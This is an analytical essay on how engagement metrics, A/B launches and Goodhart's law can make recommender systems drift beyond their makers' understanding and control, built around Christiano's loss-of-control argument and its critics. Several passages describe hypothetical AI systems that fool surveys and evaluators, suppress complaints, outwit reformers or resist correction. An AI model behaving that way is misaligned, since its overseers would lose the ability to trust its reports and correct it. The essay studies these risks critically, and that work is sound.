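# Short-term metrics in machine-learning systems and control over their long-run development

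## How metric-driven recommenders work and what losing control means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Amazon deployed the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s. Recommenders now fill the main screens of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

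Companies that run recommenders have broad, long-term goals, such as advertising revenue, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. These goals are little help when software has a moment to pick the next post because, as Narayanan points out, nobody has a good way to connect one such choice with its long-term effect. Clicks arrive within seconds, so engineers train, test and alter recommenders to raise engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the company's goals. These proxies are also short-term metrics, because a company can read them within hours or days.

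The worry is that after years of small changes, thousands of them in all, that improve short-term metrics, a recommender may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users would have chosen, and that fewer and fewer people will be able to explain its behavior or correct it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about machine learning in general. This worry combines several separate claims, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how recommenders work.

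### One feed request

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the software looks up whom that person follows and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts. According to the documentation of X's published code (X, 2026), some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from the rest of the site. To find the latter, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. On a large platform, these steps typically leave a few hundred candidates.

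A larger model now estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering are on the list, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them gets a lower score. The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, runs a final check for spam and gore, and shows the feed.

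An invented example shows how the weights affect ranking. The model predicts that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19, so B ranks first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions have not changed. The two posts tie when a comment counts exactly three times as much as a like.

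Someone has to choose weights like that five. In the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like; Narayanan reports that the company cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020. Working systems are also more complex than a two-term sum, and the full ranking function often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. For the version of its algorithm that X released in 2023, engineers defined hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained a picture, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The current version leaves nearly all of that to a single large network, so there is less code to read, but the system is hardly easier to explain.

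After each request, the service logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers train the next version of the model on those logs. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the resulting feedback loop, in which the system determines what users see, users react, and their reactions become new training data. A post that nobody saw gets no reactions, and a post at the top of the screen gets more than its merits explain, so the logs partly reflect the old ranking. De Pasquale and colleagues observe that this loop makes designing a recommender look like a control engineering problem, though designers have not traditionally treated it as one.

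### Experiments and launches

Retraining only updates the model's estimates. A new weight for comments, a new network or a new source of candidates starts as somebody's proposal, which the company tries in an A/B test. Randomly chosen users get the changed version, and analysts compare their metrics with everyone else's. If the metrics look good enough, the company launches the change to all users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how the Chinese games company NetEase makes this decision in a launch review, where staff weigh offline results, A/B results, business limits and technical readiness.

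Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a platform "maximises" something. The ranking function uses predicted clicks on individual items. Launch decisions depend on changes in clicks, impressions or quality scores over one or two weeks. Teams have goals for six to twelve months, which they measure against a holdout, a group of users who did not receive the new features. The company as a whole tracks a few topline figures, such as revenue and daily active users. Most individual changes, such as a new weight on comments, go through only the one- or two-week tests, because testing each one for half a year would delay development too much.

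The slow, company-level number by which a firm finally judges changes is its north-star metric. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, set out the arrangement at YouTube as two nested problems. Let Φ stand for everything the engineers choose, such as the network's structure and the definition of reward, and θ for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training solves the inner problem and engineers work on the outer one:

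θ\*(Φ) = the θ with the lowest proxy loss, given Φ

Φ\* = the Φ with the highest M(θ\*(Φ)), within limits such as training cost

Here M is the north-star metric. The objectives in the two lines can conflict, since a model can keep improving on a badly defined reward while users grow less satisfied. Wang and colleagues treat satisfaction as a hidden quantity that can be inferred only from delayed, noisy and sparse behaviour, so M is also a proxy, though a slower one than the reward.

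Companies could test every change directly against the north star, but many experiments fail to move it by a statistically significant amount, partly because the metric is insensitive, as *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes. Companies therefore fall back on proxies that respond sooner. Netflix has been unusually careful about choosing its proxies. Its staff built a new one from past experiments and then estimated how much the north-star metric would have gained in total under various launch rules. For instance, they compared the rule "launch the version with the largest significant gain in the old proxy" with the same rule using the new proxy. The new proxy gave the larger estimated gain. By the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix had computed the new proxy for 257 A/B tests. These results are good evidence that the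 proxy tracks the north star, but they don't show whether the north star tracks what viewers value.

Companies also set guardrail metrics, numbers that a change must not worsen beyond a fixed limit. NetEase's rule for screening candidates offline, which copies the vetoes of its launch review, lets a change through only if every protected metric k satisfies

q × (m(new) − m(current)) ≥ −ε

where m is the value of the metric, q is +1 if more is better and −1 if less is better, and ε is the loss that the engineers allow for that metric. One breach sinks the candidate, whatever it gains elsewhere. Practice varies. The short-video company Kuaishou blocks a change automatically only for severe deterioration, sends moderate cases to human reviewers and merely monitors some metrics, according to *AgentX* (2026). Spotify tests its success and guardrail metrics a second time for movement in the wrong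 direction, a procedure that *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out after remarking that the reasoning behind launch decisions is seldom transparent.

Each change gets a fresh allowance ε and is compared only with the current version, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.1 per cent and 200 launches in a row use all of it. Every launch passes, yet the protected metric falls by 18 per cent in total. This is an invented worst case. Real changes move metrics both ways, and a long holdout would expose the fall. Still, a recommender can move far from where it began without anyone having decided on the overall change.

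*Journey to 1000 models* (Meta, 2025) reports that Instagram runs more than 1,000 machine-learning models, which rank comments and notifications as well as feeds. Better tools raised the pace of launches from a few a week to more than ten, or over 500 a year. Before the engineers built a central register of models, they "couldn't stay on top of the growth", and declines in ranking quality went unnoticed. Each launch had its own justification. Meta gives the example that doubling computing costs might be worthwhile for 1 per cent more time spent in the app, but probably not for 0.05 per cent. This kind of reasoning applies to one launch at a time, but users experience the combined effect of all the launches.

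### Drift, understanding and control

People who say a platform has lost control of its algorithm may mean that the algorithm's results have drifted from the goal, that nobody understands it any more, or that nobody can steer it. These problems can occur separately in practice, so each needs its own test.

A team can detect drift only by measuring the goal in a way that it did not use to choose changes. If it has selected for watch time for three years, it cannot tell from rising watch time whether viewers are better served. It might be able to tell by asking a random sample of viewers whether the last few videos were worth their time.

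Understanding a system here means that the people responsible for it can explain its behaviour and predict the effect of a change. Before each A/B test, engineers could write down which way they expect the main metrics to move and how far, and someone could score the forecasts afterwards. If the forecasts are no more accurate than guessing the average result of past tests, the team does not understand its system in this sense, even if its members know the code well.

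The people responsible for a system control it if they can bring it to a state they choose, in reasonable time and with acceptable losses. The test is to name a state in advance, such as half as many views for copied posts by March with a loss of no more than 1 per cent of visits, and see whether the company reaches it.

A company can control a recommender without understanding it well. Engineers who cannot explain why a new version annoys people can still withdraw it. This control has limits. Meta notes that staff can end a faulty experiment and return its users to the main model, but cannot simply switch off the main model when the fault lies there. A company can also keep control of a system that has drifted. YouTube once optimised for clicks, and clickbait thumbnails became widespread. In 2012 it switched to a mixture of clicks and watch time, accepted a temporary drop in clicks, and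 reported higher retention in the long run.

Facebook's 2018 formula is harder to classify. The company meant it to favour friends and family over media and brands. By 2019 its staff had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 they cut the weight on reshares but left the weight on comments high, which quite possibly rewarded divisive posts again. Narayanan concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their recommenders, but grants that outsiders cannot know whether the 2020 change backfired. On the definitions above, the episode is better evidence of poor understanding than of lost control, because Facebook could change the weights whenever it liked but misjudged the consequences. Showing lost control would call for evidence that the company repeatedly failed to reach a definite state despite making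 reasonable sacrifices.

Suppose a firm knows that ranking by engagement keeps people scrolling longer than they would wish, but does it anyway for the advertising revenue. Milder versions of this are ordinary business practice. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, mentions a hotel-booking site that might recommend slightly more expensive hotels for the commission, and reviews a line of research on "price and profit aware" recommenders. Such a firm understands and controls its system. The system has not drifted from the firm's aim, though it may have drifted far from the users' aim. Better measurement tools would not help those users, because the disagreement is about whose aim the system should serve.

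The term "bearable cost" leaves room for evasion, because a firm that was unwilling to do better can say it was unable to. In early 2021 Facebook used survey answers to train a model to detect posts that people considered "bad for the world". The first version that worked suppressed objectionable posts, but people also opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Facebook had shown that it could suppress the posts and then chose not to accept the drop in use, which looks like control combined with other priorities. A firm whose rivals would have permanently taken the lost users could answer that it had no real choice, and past some point that answer is fair. A test of control should therefore specify in advance how large a loss counts as bearable.

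### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Of the three, drift has the best-developed theory. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) applies this to machine learning. This explanation is rather loose. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, and all four occur in recommenders.

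Regressional Goodhart is plain luck. Suppose that the measured effect of a change is its true effect plus noise, M = G + noise. Whoever picks the changes with the highest M picks the good ones and the lucky ones together. If true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, and the noise with one of 0.2 per cent (both bell-shaped), the expected true effect is

M × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = M / 5

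and a measured gain of 0.5 per cent is worth 0.1 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Taken alone it is mild, since the change with the higher reading is still the better bet. It becomes nastier when results accumulate. In NetEase's automated system a candidate that beats the current version by a set margin, in a single offline run, becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Zhang and colleagues call the danger a "KEEP ratchet": lucky acceptances pile up, and the record climbs steadily whether or not the recommender is improving. They offer no count of flukes, and nine launch reviews did document gains in live tests, so noise is unlikely to be the whole story.

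Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy takes values so high that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. A click may be a decent sign of interest among ordinary posts, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that users were more likely than average to call a post "bad for the world" if it had very high reach, especially in the top 1 or 2 per cent. Ranking by engagement puts these posts in front of millions of people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

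A correlation can also fail because someone acts on it, a problem called causal Goodhart. At YouTube, an AI agent that searches the logs for ideas produced the hypothesis that "videos that are shared yield higher watch time", supported by averages. Sharing may increase watch time, or people may share the videos that already hold their attention. In the second case, a bigger share button will increase sharing but not watch time. The same problem affects the choice of ranking weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that estimates from logged behaviour are precise but biased by unseen differences between users, whereas experiments that avoid the bias have to be many, large and long.

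The remaining variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires other people who exploit the metric. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn high engagement. They had worked out what scored well on the metric and supplied it without the community that the metric was supposed to indicate. One forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the original law was about. Both objections are reasonable, but neither affects the examples.

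A/B tests protect against some of this. Larger samples reduce noise, and randomisation separates a change's effects from mere correlations, so the causal variant mostly causes harm earlier, when engineers derive rewards and weights from logs. Tests protect much less against adversaries. A page owner in Macedonia adapts over months to the feed that most people see, and the copied posts then reach both groups in the experiment. As for the extremal variant, the Netflix staff chose past tests that resembled the ones they expected to run next. This is sensible, because a proxy fitted to old changes is reliable only for similar new ones, but it is unclear how long the resemblance lasts at ten launches a week.

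## The argument from measurable goals to loss of control

Goodhart's law explains how a recommender can drift away from its makers' goal, but not why the makers would fail to correct the drift. YouTube, for example, made such a correction when it added watch time to clicks as a metric. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that such corrections will eventually stop working. Part II of his essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Part I, "You get what you measure", concerns systems that succeed at the measurable tasks people give them, and it applies fairly directly to short-term metrics.

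### Bob, Alice and the four premises

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever leads him to vote for Alice. Both methods work for any goal that is easy to measure within a short time. A friend might instead want to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend cannot try a hundred ways of advising Bob and keep the best, because no result shows which advice was good. Data still help, but according to Christiano the friend must understand why the advice should turn out well, even to know what to learn from new data.

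His other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty versus increasing their knowledge. For a recommender, the contrast might be between keeping Bob watching for another ten minutes and showing him videos that in a year he will be glad he watched.

The argument has four premises:

1. Machine learning favours measurable goals. They are already easier to pursue than other goals, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well.
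2. Proxies part from goals under strong optimisation. People use proxies to direct this power at what they care about, but in time the proxies improve while the goals do not.
3. Human understanding declines. People's reasoning about what is happening loses ground to methods that trial and error has honed.
4. People come to select repairs by metric as well. At first they notice problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Once the system is too complex for anyone to work out a repair by thinking, they try many repairs and keep those that do best on some other measurable objective, perhaps a slower one.

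The conclusion is that people gradually lose the ability to steer, and they may never agree that this has happened. This conclusion depends heavily on the premise about repairs. If people who understand the problem can still fix it, the rest of the argument describes an expensive inconvenience rather than a loss of control.

Christiano describes a society in which AI does much of the work of companies, police forces and legislatures. He assumes that researchers have failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. A recommender system operates on a much smaller scale, and its owner can switch it off.

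Parts of the argument are older. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt listed information feeds and financial trading among the tasks that people were already handing to opaque systems. He blamed opacity for problems in trading such as the Flash Crash of 2010. He warned that as opaque systems grew more complex, people might lose the ability to understand them or intervene in them.

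In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon applied this kind of reasoning to Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter. They argued that thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power were devoted to raising clicks, time spent and daily active users, which correlate only weakly with what users care about.

### Why measurable goals might gain the advantage

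Steinhardt's essay gives a good reason to expect the gap to last. A system that has learned a false fact makes wrong predictions and can learn from the errors, but it gets much less feedback about values. For example, if a recommender overestimates the chance that Bob will click on a video, the log shows the mistake within seconds, but the log records any click as a success, even if the video does him no good.

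The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that measurable goals win out only where an organisation's success depends on people who look at shallow numbers. Where success depends on actual results, in his view, chasing such numbers tends to lead to failure. A company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable growth, and a company that maximises short-term customer retention loses customers in the long term. Christiano replies that making money, gaining users and surviving are measurable goals too, and that firms do well because their short-term proxies are connected to these longer-term goals.

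Ngo seems right that a video site will lose out to competitors if it fills its pages with clickbait, provided that viewers leave soon enough for the company to notice. That is a reason to expect firms to rely less on clicks and more on retention. But success in the market depends on revenue and use, so a firm still benefits from viewers who regret the hours they spent but come back anyway.

Ngo also thinks the competitive pressure is weaker than the argument requires. He argues that the largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, that governments can punish firms that cause serious harm, and that the economy depends more on innovation than on optimising known metrics. He does allow for races to the bottom in a few domains, such as the addictiveness of newsfeeds, so his general scepticism is little reason to worry less about recommenders.

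The police systems in Christiano's story eventually suppress complaints, fool surveys and outwit reformers, which would require software to reason about as broadly as a person. Ngo asks why software that capable could not learn to pursue a vague goal such as "reduce crime", since people manage to follow vague instructions. Christiano answers that a system may learn to do what its evaluators rate highly, which is close to doing what they want but differs from it when the evaluators can be fooled. He regards it as an open question which of the two a system will learn. Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument during this exchange but still thought that a system would more naturally learn to obey instructions. A recommender built on a capable language model might well understand Bob's request for fewer political quarrels, but whether it acts on the request depends partly on whether its makers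 launch the version that does so or the version with more watch time.

A forum writer called grue_slinky asks why anyone should single out measurability. Machine learning also favours tasks with massive datasets, and it has been weak at learning causes. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but economists have at most a few hundred data points, too few for deep learning. One could tell an alarming story about any of these imbalances. A reader replied that the other weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved, and that getting a system to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the problem most likely to remain unsolved. This forecast could be wrong, but the objection is weakest for recommenders anyway, because they have both quick measurements and enormous datasets.

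Christiano does not treat every side effect of a feed as an example of his argument. If Facebook's ranking increased political polarisation, he would say that it steered the world towards polarisation only in the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast, since improving the ranking model would not necessarily make it better at polarising people. A/B testing comes closer to what he has in mind, because a company that tests on more users and over longer periods does push the world towards whatever the tests select for. For recommenders, the argument is therefore at least as much about thousands of launch decisions as about the model that ranks posts.

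### Vinegar, crime figures and the distance between proxy and goal

grue_slinky's main objection is historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to problems with linear costs and limits. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the IBM 701 computer prescribed. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. In grue_slinky's view this is how new methods usually spread: people try them on everything, notice where they fail and stop, seldom with much harm done.

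Dantzig could check his computer-generated diet and notice the 500 gallons of vinegar before anyone followed it. A recommender shows its choices to millions of people before any employee has looked at them. Its mistakes are also harder to spot, since a slightly worse feed still looks normal.

Philosophers raise a more basic reservation: a proxy may be worth having even if it is wrong. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, grants that people can use proxies to make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. The alternative is often worse, because nobody can write down everything that matters and calculate with it. The trouble comes from maximising the proxy. A university department that starts counting publications may do better research for a while, but if it keeps pushing the count up, its members will publish many variations of the same paper. Neth argues that maximising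 a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing if it drives out something unmeasured that contributes enough to the value of their present situation.

The argument must show that companies pursue clicks, or whatever metric replaces them, so far that the harm exceeds the benefit. It is not enough to show that clicks are an imperfect sign of satisfaction, which is widely accepted.

Human institutions offer examples on both sides. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity and which influences officers' promotion and pay. Cities became much safer at first. Later, officers under-reported crimes to lower the crime figures, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to raise the activity figures. In one year New York's reported crime was down by 80 per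 cent, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they need to be treated with caution. By the officers' own estimate, crime still fell a great deal, which illustrates that a proxy can become badly inflated while the goal improves. Clarke thinks CompStat may nonetheless have made cities less safe than they would have been without it, because other successful programmes began at the same time. The pressure on academics to publish is a milder case. It does some harm, but much important work continues, and no clearly better system is available.

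grue_slinky also pointed out that by the end of the 2010s machine learning was already in wide use, and asked when the predicted damage would show. Several people answered by pointing to social media. Clarke, for instance, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by making its users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. That would be a preference shift, a change in what users want that the system itself has caused. As a description of how a click-maximising system could gain, this is coherent. It is not evidence that any platform's system has done it.

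Vendrov and Nixon originally wrote that recommenders harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalised people politically. On 18 October 2021, after a reader's comment, they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. That is fair, because their main argument was that work on recommenders would yield lessons for the alignment of more advanced AI. But their estimate of the direct damage does depend on that evidence. They made a rough count of the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which came to 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. They then assumed that better recommenders would improve this time by 1 per cent, a figure that weak evidence of harm cannot establish. This gives a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. They called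 1 per cent conservative, but also said the total could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

### Losing ground on understanding

In 2015 Steinhardt gave several engineering reasons why people understand machine-learning systems poorly. The models have too many parameters for anyone to follow how they reach a prediction. They also lack the separate modules that let engineers change one part of an ordinary program without affecting the rest, a problem he describes with the borrowed phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything". And a model that works on one set of data can fail on another that looks similar. One program for picking out names in text was right 92 per cent of the time on its original data and 58 per cent of the time on data that seemed much the same. Engineers may therefore know how every part of such a system was built and still be unable to predict what a change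 will do.

By 2023 Steinhardt was arguing more broadly that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that adjust to their surroundings and to one another. Attempts to control such systems often backfire. A city may build a highway to relieve congestion, only for the road to attract new drivers and make traffic worse. If the city diverts cars from one street, they may fill the next, because several streets do the same job. The page owners in Macedonia who worked out what Facebook's ranking rewarded were adapting in much the same way. Steinhardt acknowledged that the worst features of these systems, such as active resistance to change, were not yet common in neural networks taken alone. He expected them to become common, and noted that a network, its users and the internet already form a larger adaptive system.

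One critic called this nearly circular, since part of what people mean by "complex" is "hard to understand". The objection is partly right, but defining the systems by adaptation largely avoids it, because observation can then settle whether having parts that respond to one another makes a system hard to control. A thermostat and a room, for example, respond to each other but are not hard to control.

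Commenters on Clarke's essay also disagreed about whether software is harder to understand than the people it replaces. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, holds that machine-learning systems are far more interpretable than humans. Another commenter replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because one can ask the editor. Engineers can, however, rerun a network with a single input changed, which nobody can do with an editor. Shah replied that it matters whether software replaces a person or a whole institution, and that an institution run by a single model would probably be harder to understand than one run by people. Instagram, which uses more than 1,000 models, is perhaps closer to an institution than to an editor, although having many separate models may help engineers find faults.

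Ngo adds that automation can improve understanding. Central planners today know little about many important parts of the economy, and a more automated economy would let them track more quantities and analyse them with better tools. Christiano accepts that AI will help people steer in many ways, but he argues that people can become better informed and still lose influence if other forms of reasoning improve faster. In a single company, this relative decline matters only if the difficulty of supervising the recommender grows faster than the supervisors' tools improve. The argument does not establish whether that will happen.

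### Repairs and the metrics that select them

People can judge a system with two kinds of measurement. Some are easy enough to repeat millions of times in training. Others are too laborious for that, but people can use them to decide whether to keep a system that is already running. Ngo puts a lot of weight on this difference, because laborious evaluations can follow effects for years and occupy whole academic disciplines, and a system that was never trained on them has not learned to exploit them. Christiano expects the gap to be small. He argues that developers will look for designs that also do well on the laborious evaluations, which will turn those evaluations into targets. He thinks the two kinds of measurement differ only in degree, whereas what people really want is a different kind of thing from either.

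In recommender systems, a measurement becomes more of a target the more often a company selects by it. A company that makes 500 launches a year based on short tests selects by the short-term metric 500 times, but if it reads a six-month holdout twice a year, it can act on that result only twice. The holdout is therefore much harder to exploit, as Ngo's argument implies. For the same reason, the company can steer very little by it, and a bad result does not show which of 250 launches caused it.

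Steinhardt's critic also argued that Steinhardt's examples mostly describe a single attempt, whereas repeated attempts should produce information that guides later ones. A city that builds a useless highway learns from it and, if it cares enough about traffic, can try tolls next. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time is another example. One could reply on Christiano's behalf that the information has to be about the goal. If YouTube judges each new proxy by retention, even a long series of attempts will mostly teach it about retention.

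Neth considers a modest version of this strategy, called "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can, optimise it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They only need to know whether things are improving, not how good things are. The method is not guaranteed to reach the best outcome, and Neth notes that an organisation may keep optimising the proxy for legal or institutional reasons after it has failed. The premise about declining understanding also challenges the method, since people who cannot tell better from worse do not know when to stop. User surveys that play no part in launch decisions offer some protection against this.

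Clarke gives five reasons why people may fail to repair a problem even when they know that something is wrong. Competitors may each be better off keeping a harmful system unless all of them give it up together. Those who profit from the system may lobby against restrictions, as Facebook did in 2019, spending $17 million on lobbying in the United States. People may be unsure whether anything is wrong because the measured quantities all look good. Society may come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems may resist, either by keeping the numbers reassuring or by actively opposing attempts to change them.

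Competition, lobbying and doubt all apply to recommenders now. Dependence, which Clarke compares to relying on electricity, applies much less, since a social network can still list posts by date. There is little sign that recommenders resist correction, except that a fix may lower the metrics by which the company judges it. Shah considers dependence and resistance the main reasons to expect society to get stuck. If he is right, recommenders can provide good evidence about drift but not about permanent loss of control.

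Vendrov and Nixon expected repairs to succeed. They predicted that technology companies and investors would commit a great deal of money and talent once someone had shown that recommenders aligned with users' values were practical and profitable. They also gave about a 30 per cent chance that their model of the problem was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine their analysis. If a fix spreads because it is profitable, companies are still choosing it by a metric. This does no harm as long as profit and users' interests coincide. Where they differ, the same techniques can serve either one, and Vendrov and Nixon note that a system able to reduce anger can also increase it.

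### Extending the argument to whole institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from particular systems and their proxies to economies, cultures and states. These institutions serve people partly because people direct them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content, whatever their leaders value. If AI takes over the work, those reasons weaken.

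The loss can then spread. Companies that need fewer workers gain economic power, which they can use to influence laws and public opinion, and these changes make it easier to replace more people. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. This adds to Christiano's story because it doesn't require anyone to choose a bad proxy. An institution might pursue the same objective as before but treat people worse because it no longer relies on them to achieve it.

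Clarke uses the colonisation of New Zealand as a historical parallel. Individual Māori tribes gained from selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the sales harmed the Māori collectively. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and more settlers followed. When British and Māori aims later diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The case shows that individually reasonable bargains can end in a lasting loss of influence. It is weaker as a precedent for the argument about proxies, since the British were people with purposes of their own from the beginning.

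Ngo's doubts apply at this scale too. He sees political institutions as slow, wasteful and nearly immune to over-optimisation. He also expects millions of systems with different simple goals to mostly cancel one another out. A recommender earns nothing without an audience, so it still depends on people in the way that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes as protective. That dependence gives a company a reason to keep people watching, whether or not doing so serves them.

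### Evidence that would bear on each premise

Researchers could test whether machine learning favours measurable goals by comparing how quick and slow measures change when a company adopts more powerful models. If the premise is true, clicks and watch time should improve more than users' considered judgements of their feeds. If the two improve together, or if firms that optimise slower measures regularly overtake those that optimise quick ones, Ngo's argument is stronger.

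A weak correlation between clicks and satisfaction provides little evidence about whether proxies diverge from goals under strong optimisation. Testing this requires measuring how the relation changes as optimisation gets stronger. An experiment could give some users a feed ranked lightly by engagement and others a feed ranked heavily by it, then measure satisfaction or well-being in a way that played no part in the ranking. The results would support the premise if satisfaction or well-being stopped improving and then declined as engagement continued to rise. Long experiments are more informative here than short ones because habits and tastes take time to change.

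Showing that engineers understand their systems less than they used to requires a comparison over time. Companies could make one by keeping and scoring engineers' forecasts of their own A/B tests for years, or by recording how long it takes to trace faults to their causes. A complaint that today's system is baffling is much weaker evidence, because engineers may have found the system of ten years ago baffling too.

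The useful evidence about repairs is in records of particular decisions. These may show that staff diagnosed a problem and designed a remedy, or that they tried twenty variants and kept the one that reduced engagement the least. It also matters whether the problem came back. Repeated failure to reach a named state without unacceptable losses would be strong evidence for the premise, while strong evidence against it would be a company that reached such a state and held it for years, on a measure it had never used to choose launches.

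## Mathematical results on maximising an incomplete measure

The claim that proxies diverge from goals under strong optimisation is the easiest of the four premises to state mathematically, and researchers have proved several versions of it. These rest on different assumptions, and maximising a proxy works well under some assumptions, so the relevance of the results to recommenders depends on which ones recommenders meet.

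### Selection under noise

In the earlier example of lucky A/B tests, the true gain averaged a fifth of the measured gain because the noise was twice as large as the true effects. If the true value V and the error X instead each independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a change with a measured effect M = V + X of +2 is worth +1 on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula, which also covers errors that depend on the value. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, then

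average V = M × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is M / 2. They prove it for changes that score above a very high cut-off, and for bell curves it also holds at any single reading. When true values vary more than errors do, the fraction is always positive, so a company that selects more strictly keeps gaining. But the correlation between M and V among the selected changes shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, because their scores bunch just above it and no longer separate the better changes from the worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

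The fraction can turn negative when errors vary more than values. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −1/4, so each extra point on the metric goes with a quarter of a point less value. This could happen if the worst videos drew far more clicks than their value justified. Such a proxy is bad even in ordinary data, so a company that asked viewers about a random sample of videos would find the negative correlation. Proxies that fail only at the extremes are more troublesome because they look good in ordinary data.

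### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for wealth but not for human height. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider someone who keeps only the options whose score, V + X, exceeds a threshold, where V is an option's true value and X is the error. They assume that V and X are independent, that X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average value of the options kept then approaches the average of all options, which is what choosing at random would give. This happens because almost all the very high scores come from ordinary options with enormous errors. If instead the errors have a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average value of the options kept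 grows indefinitely.

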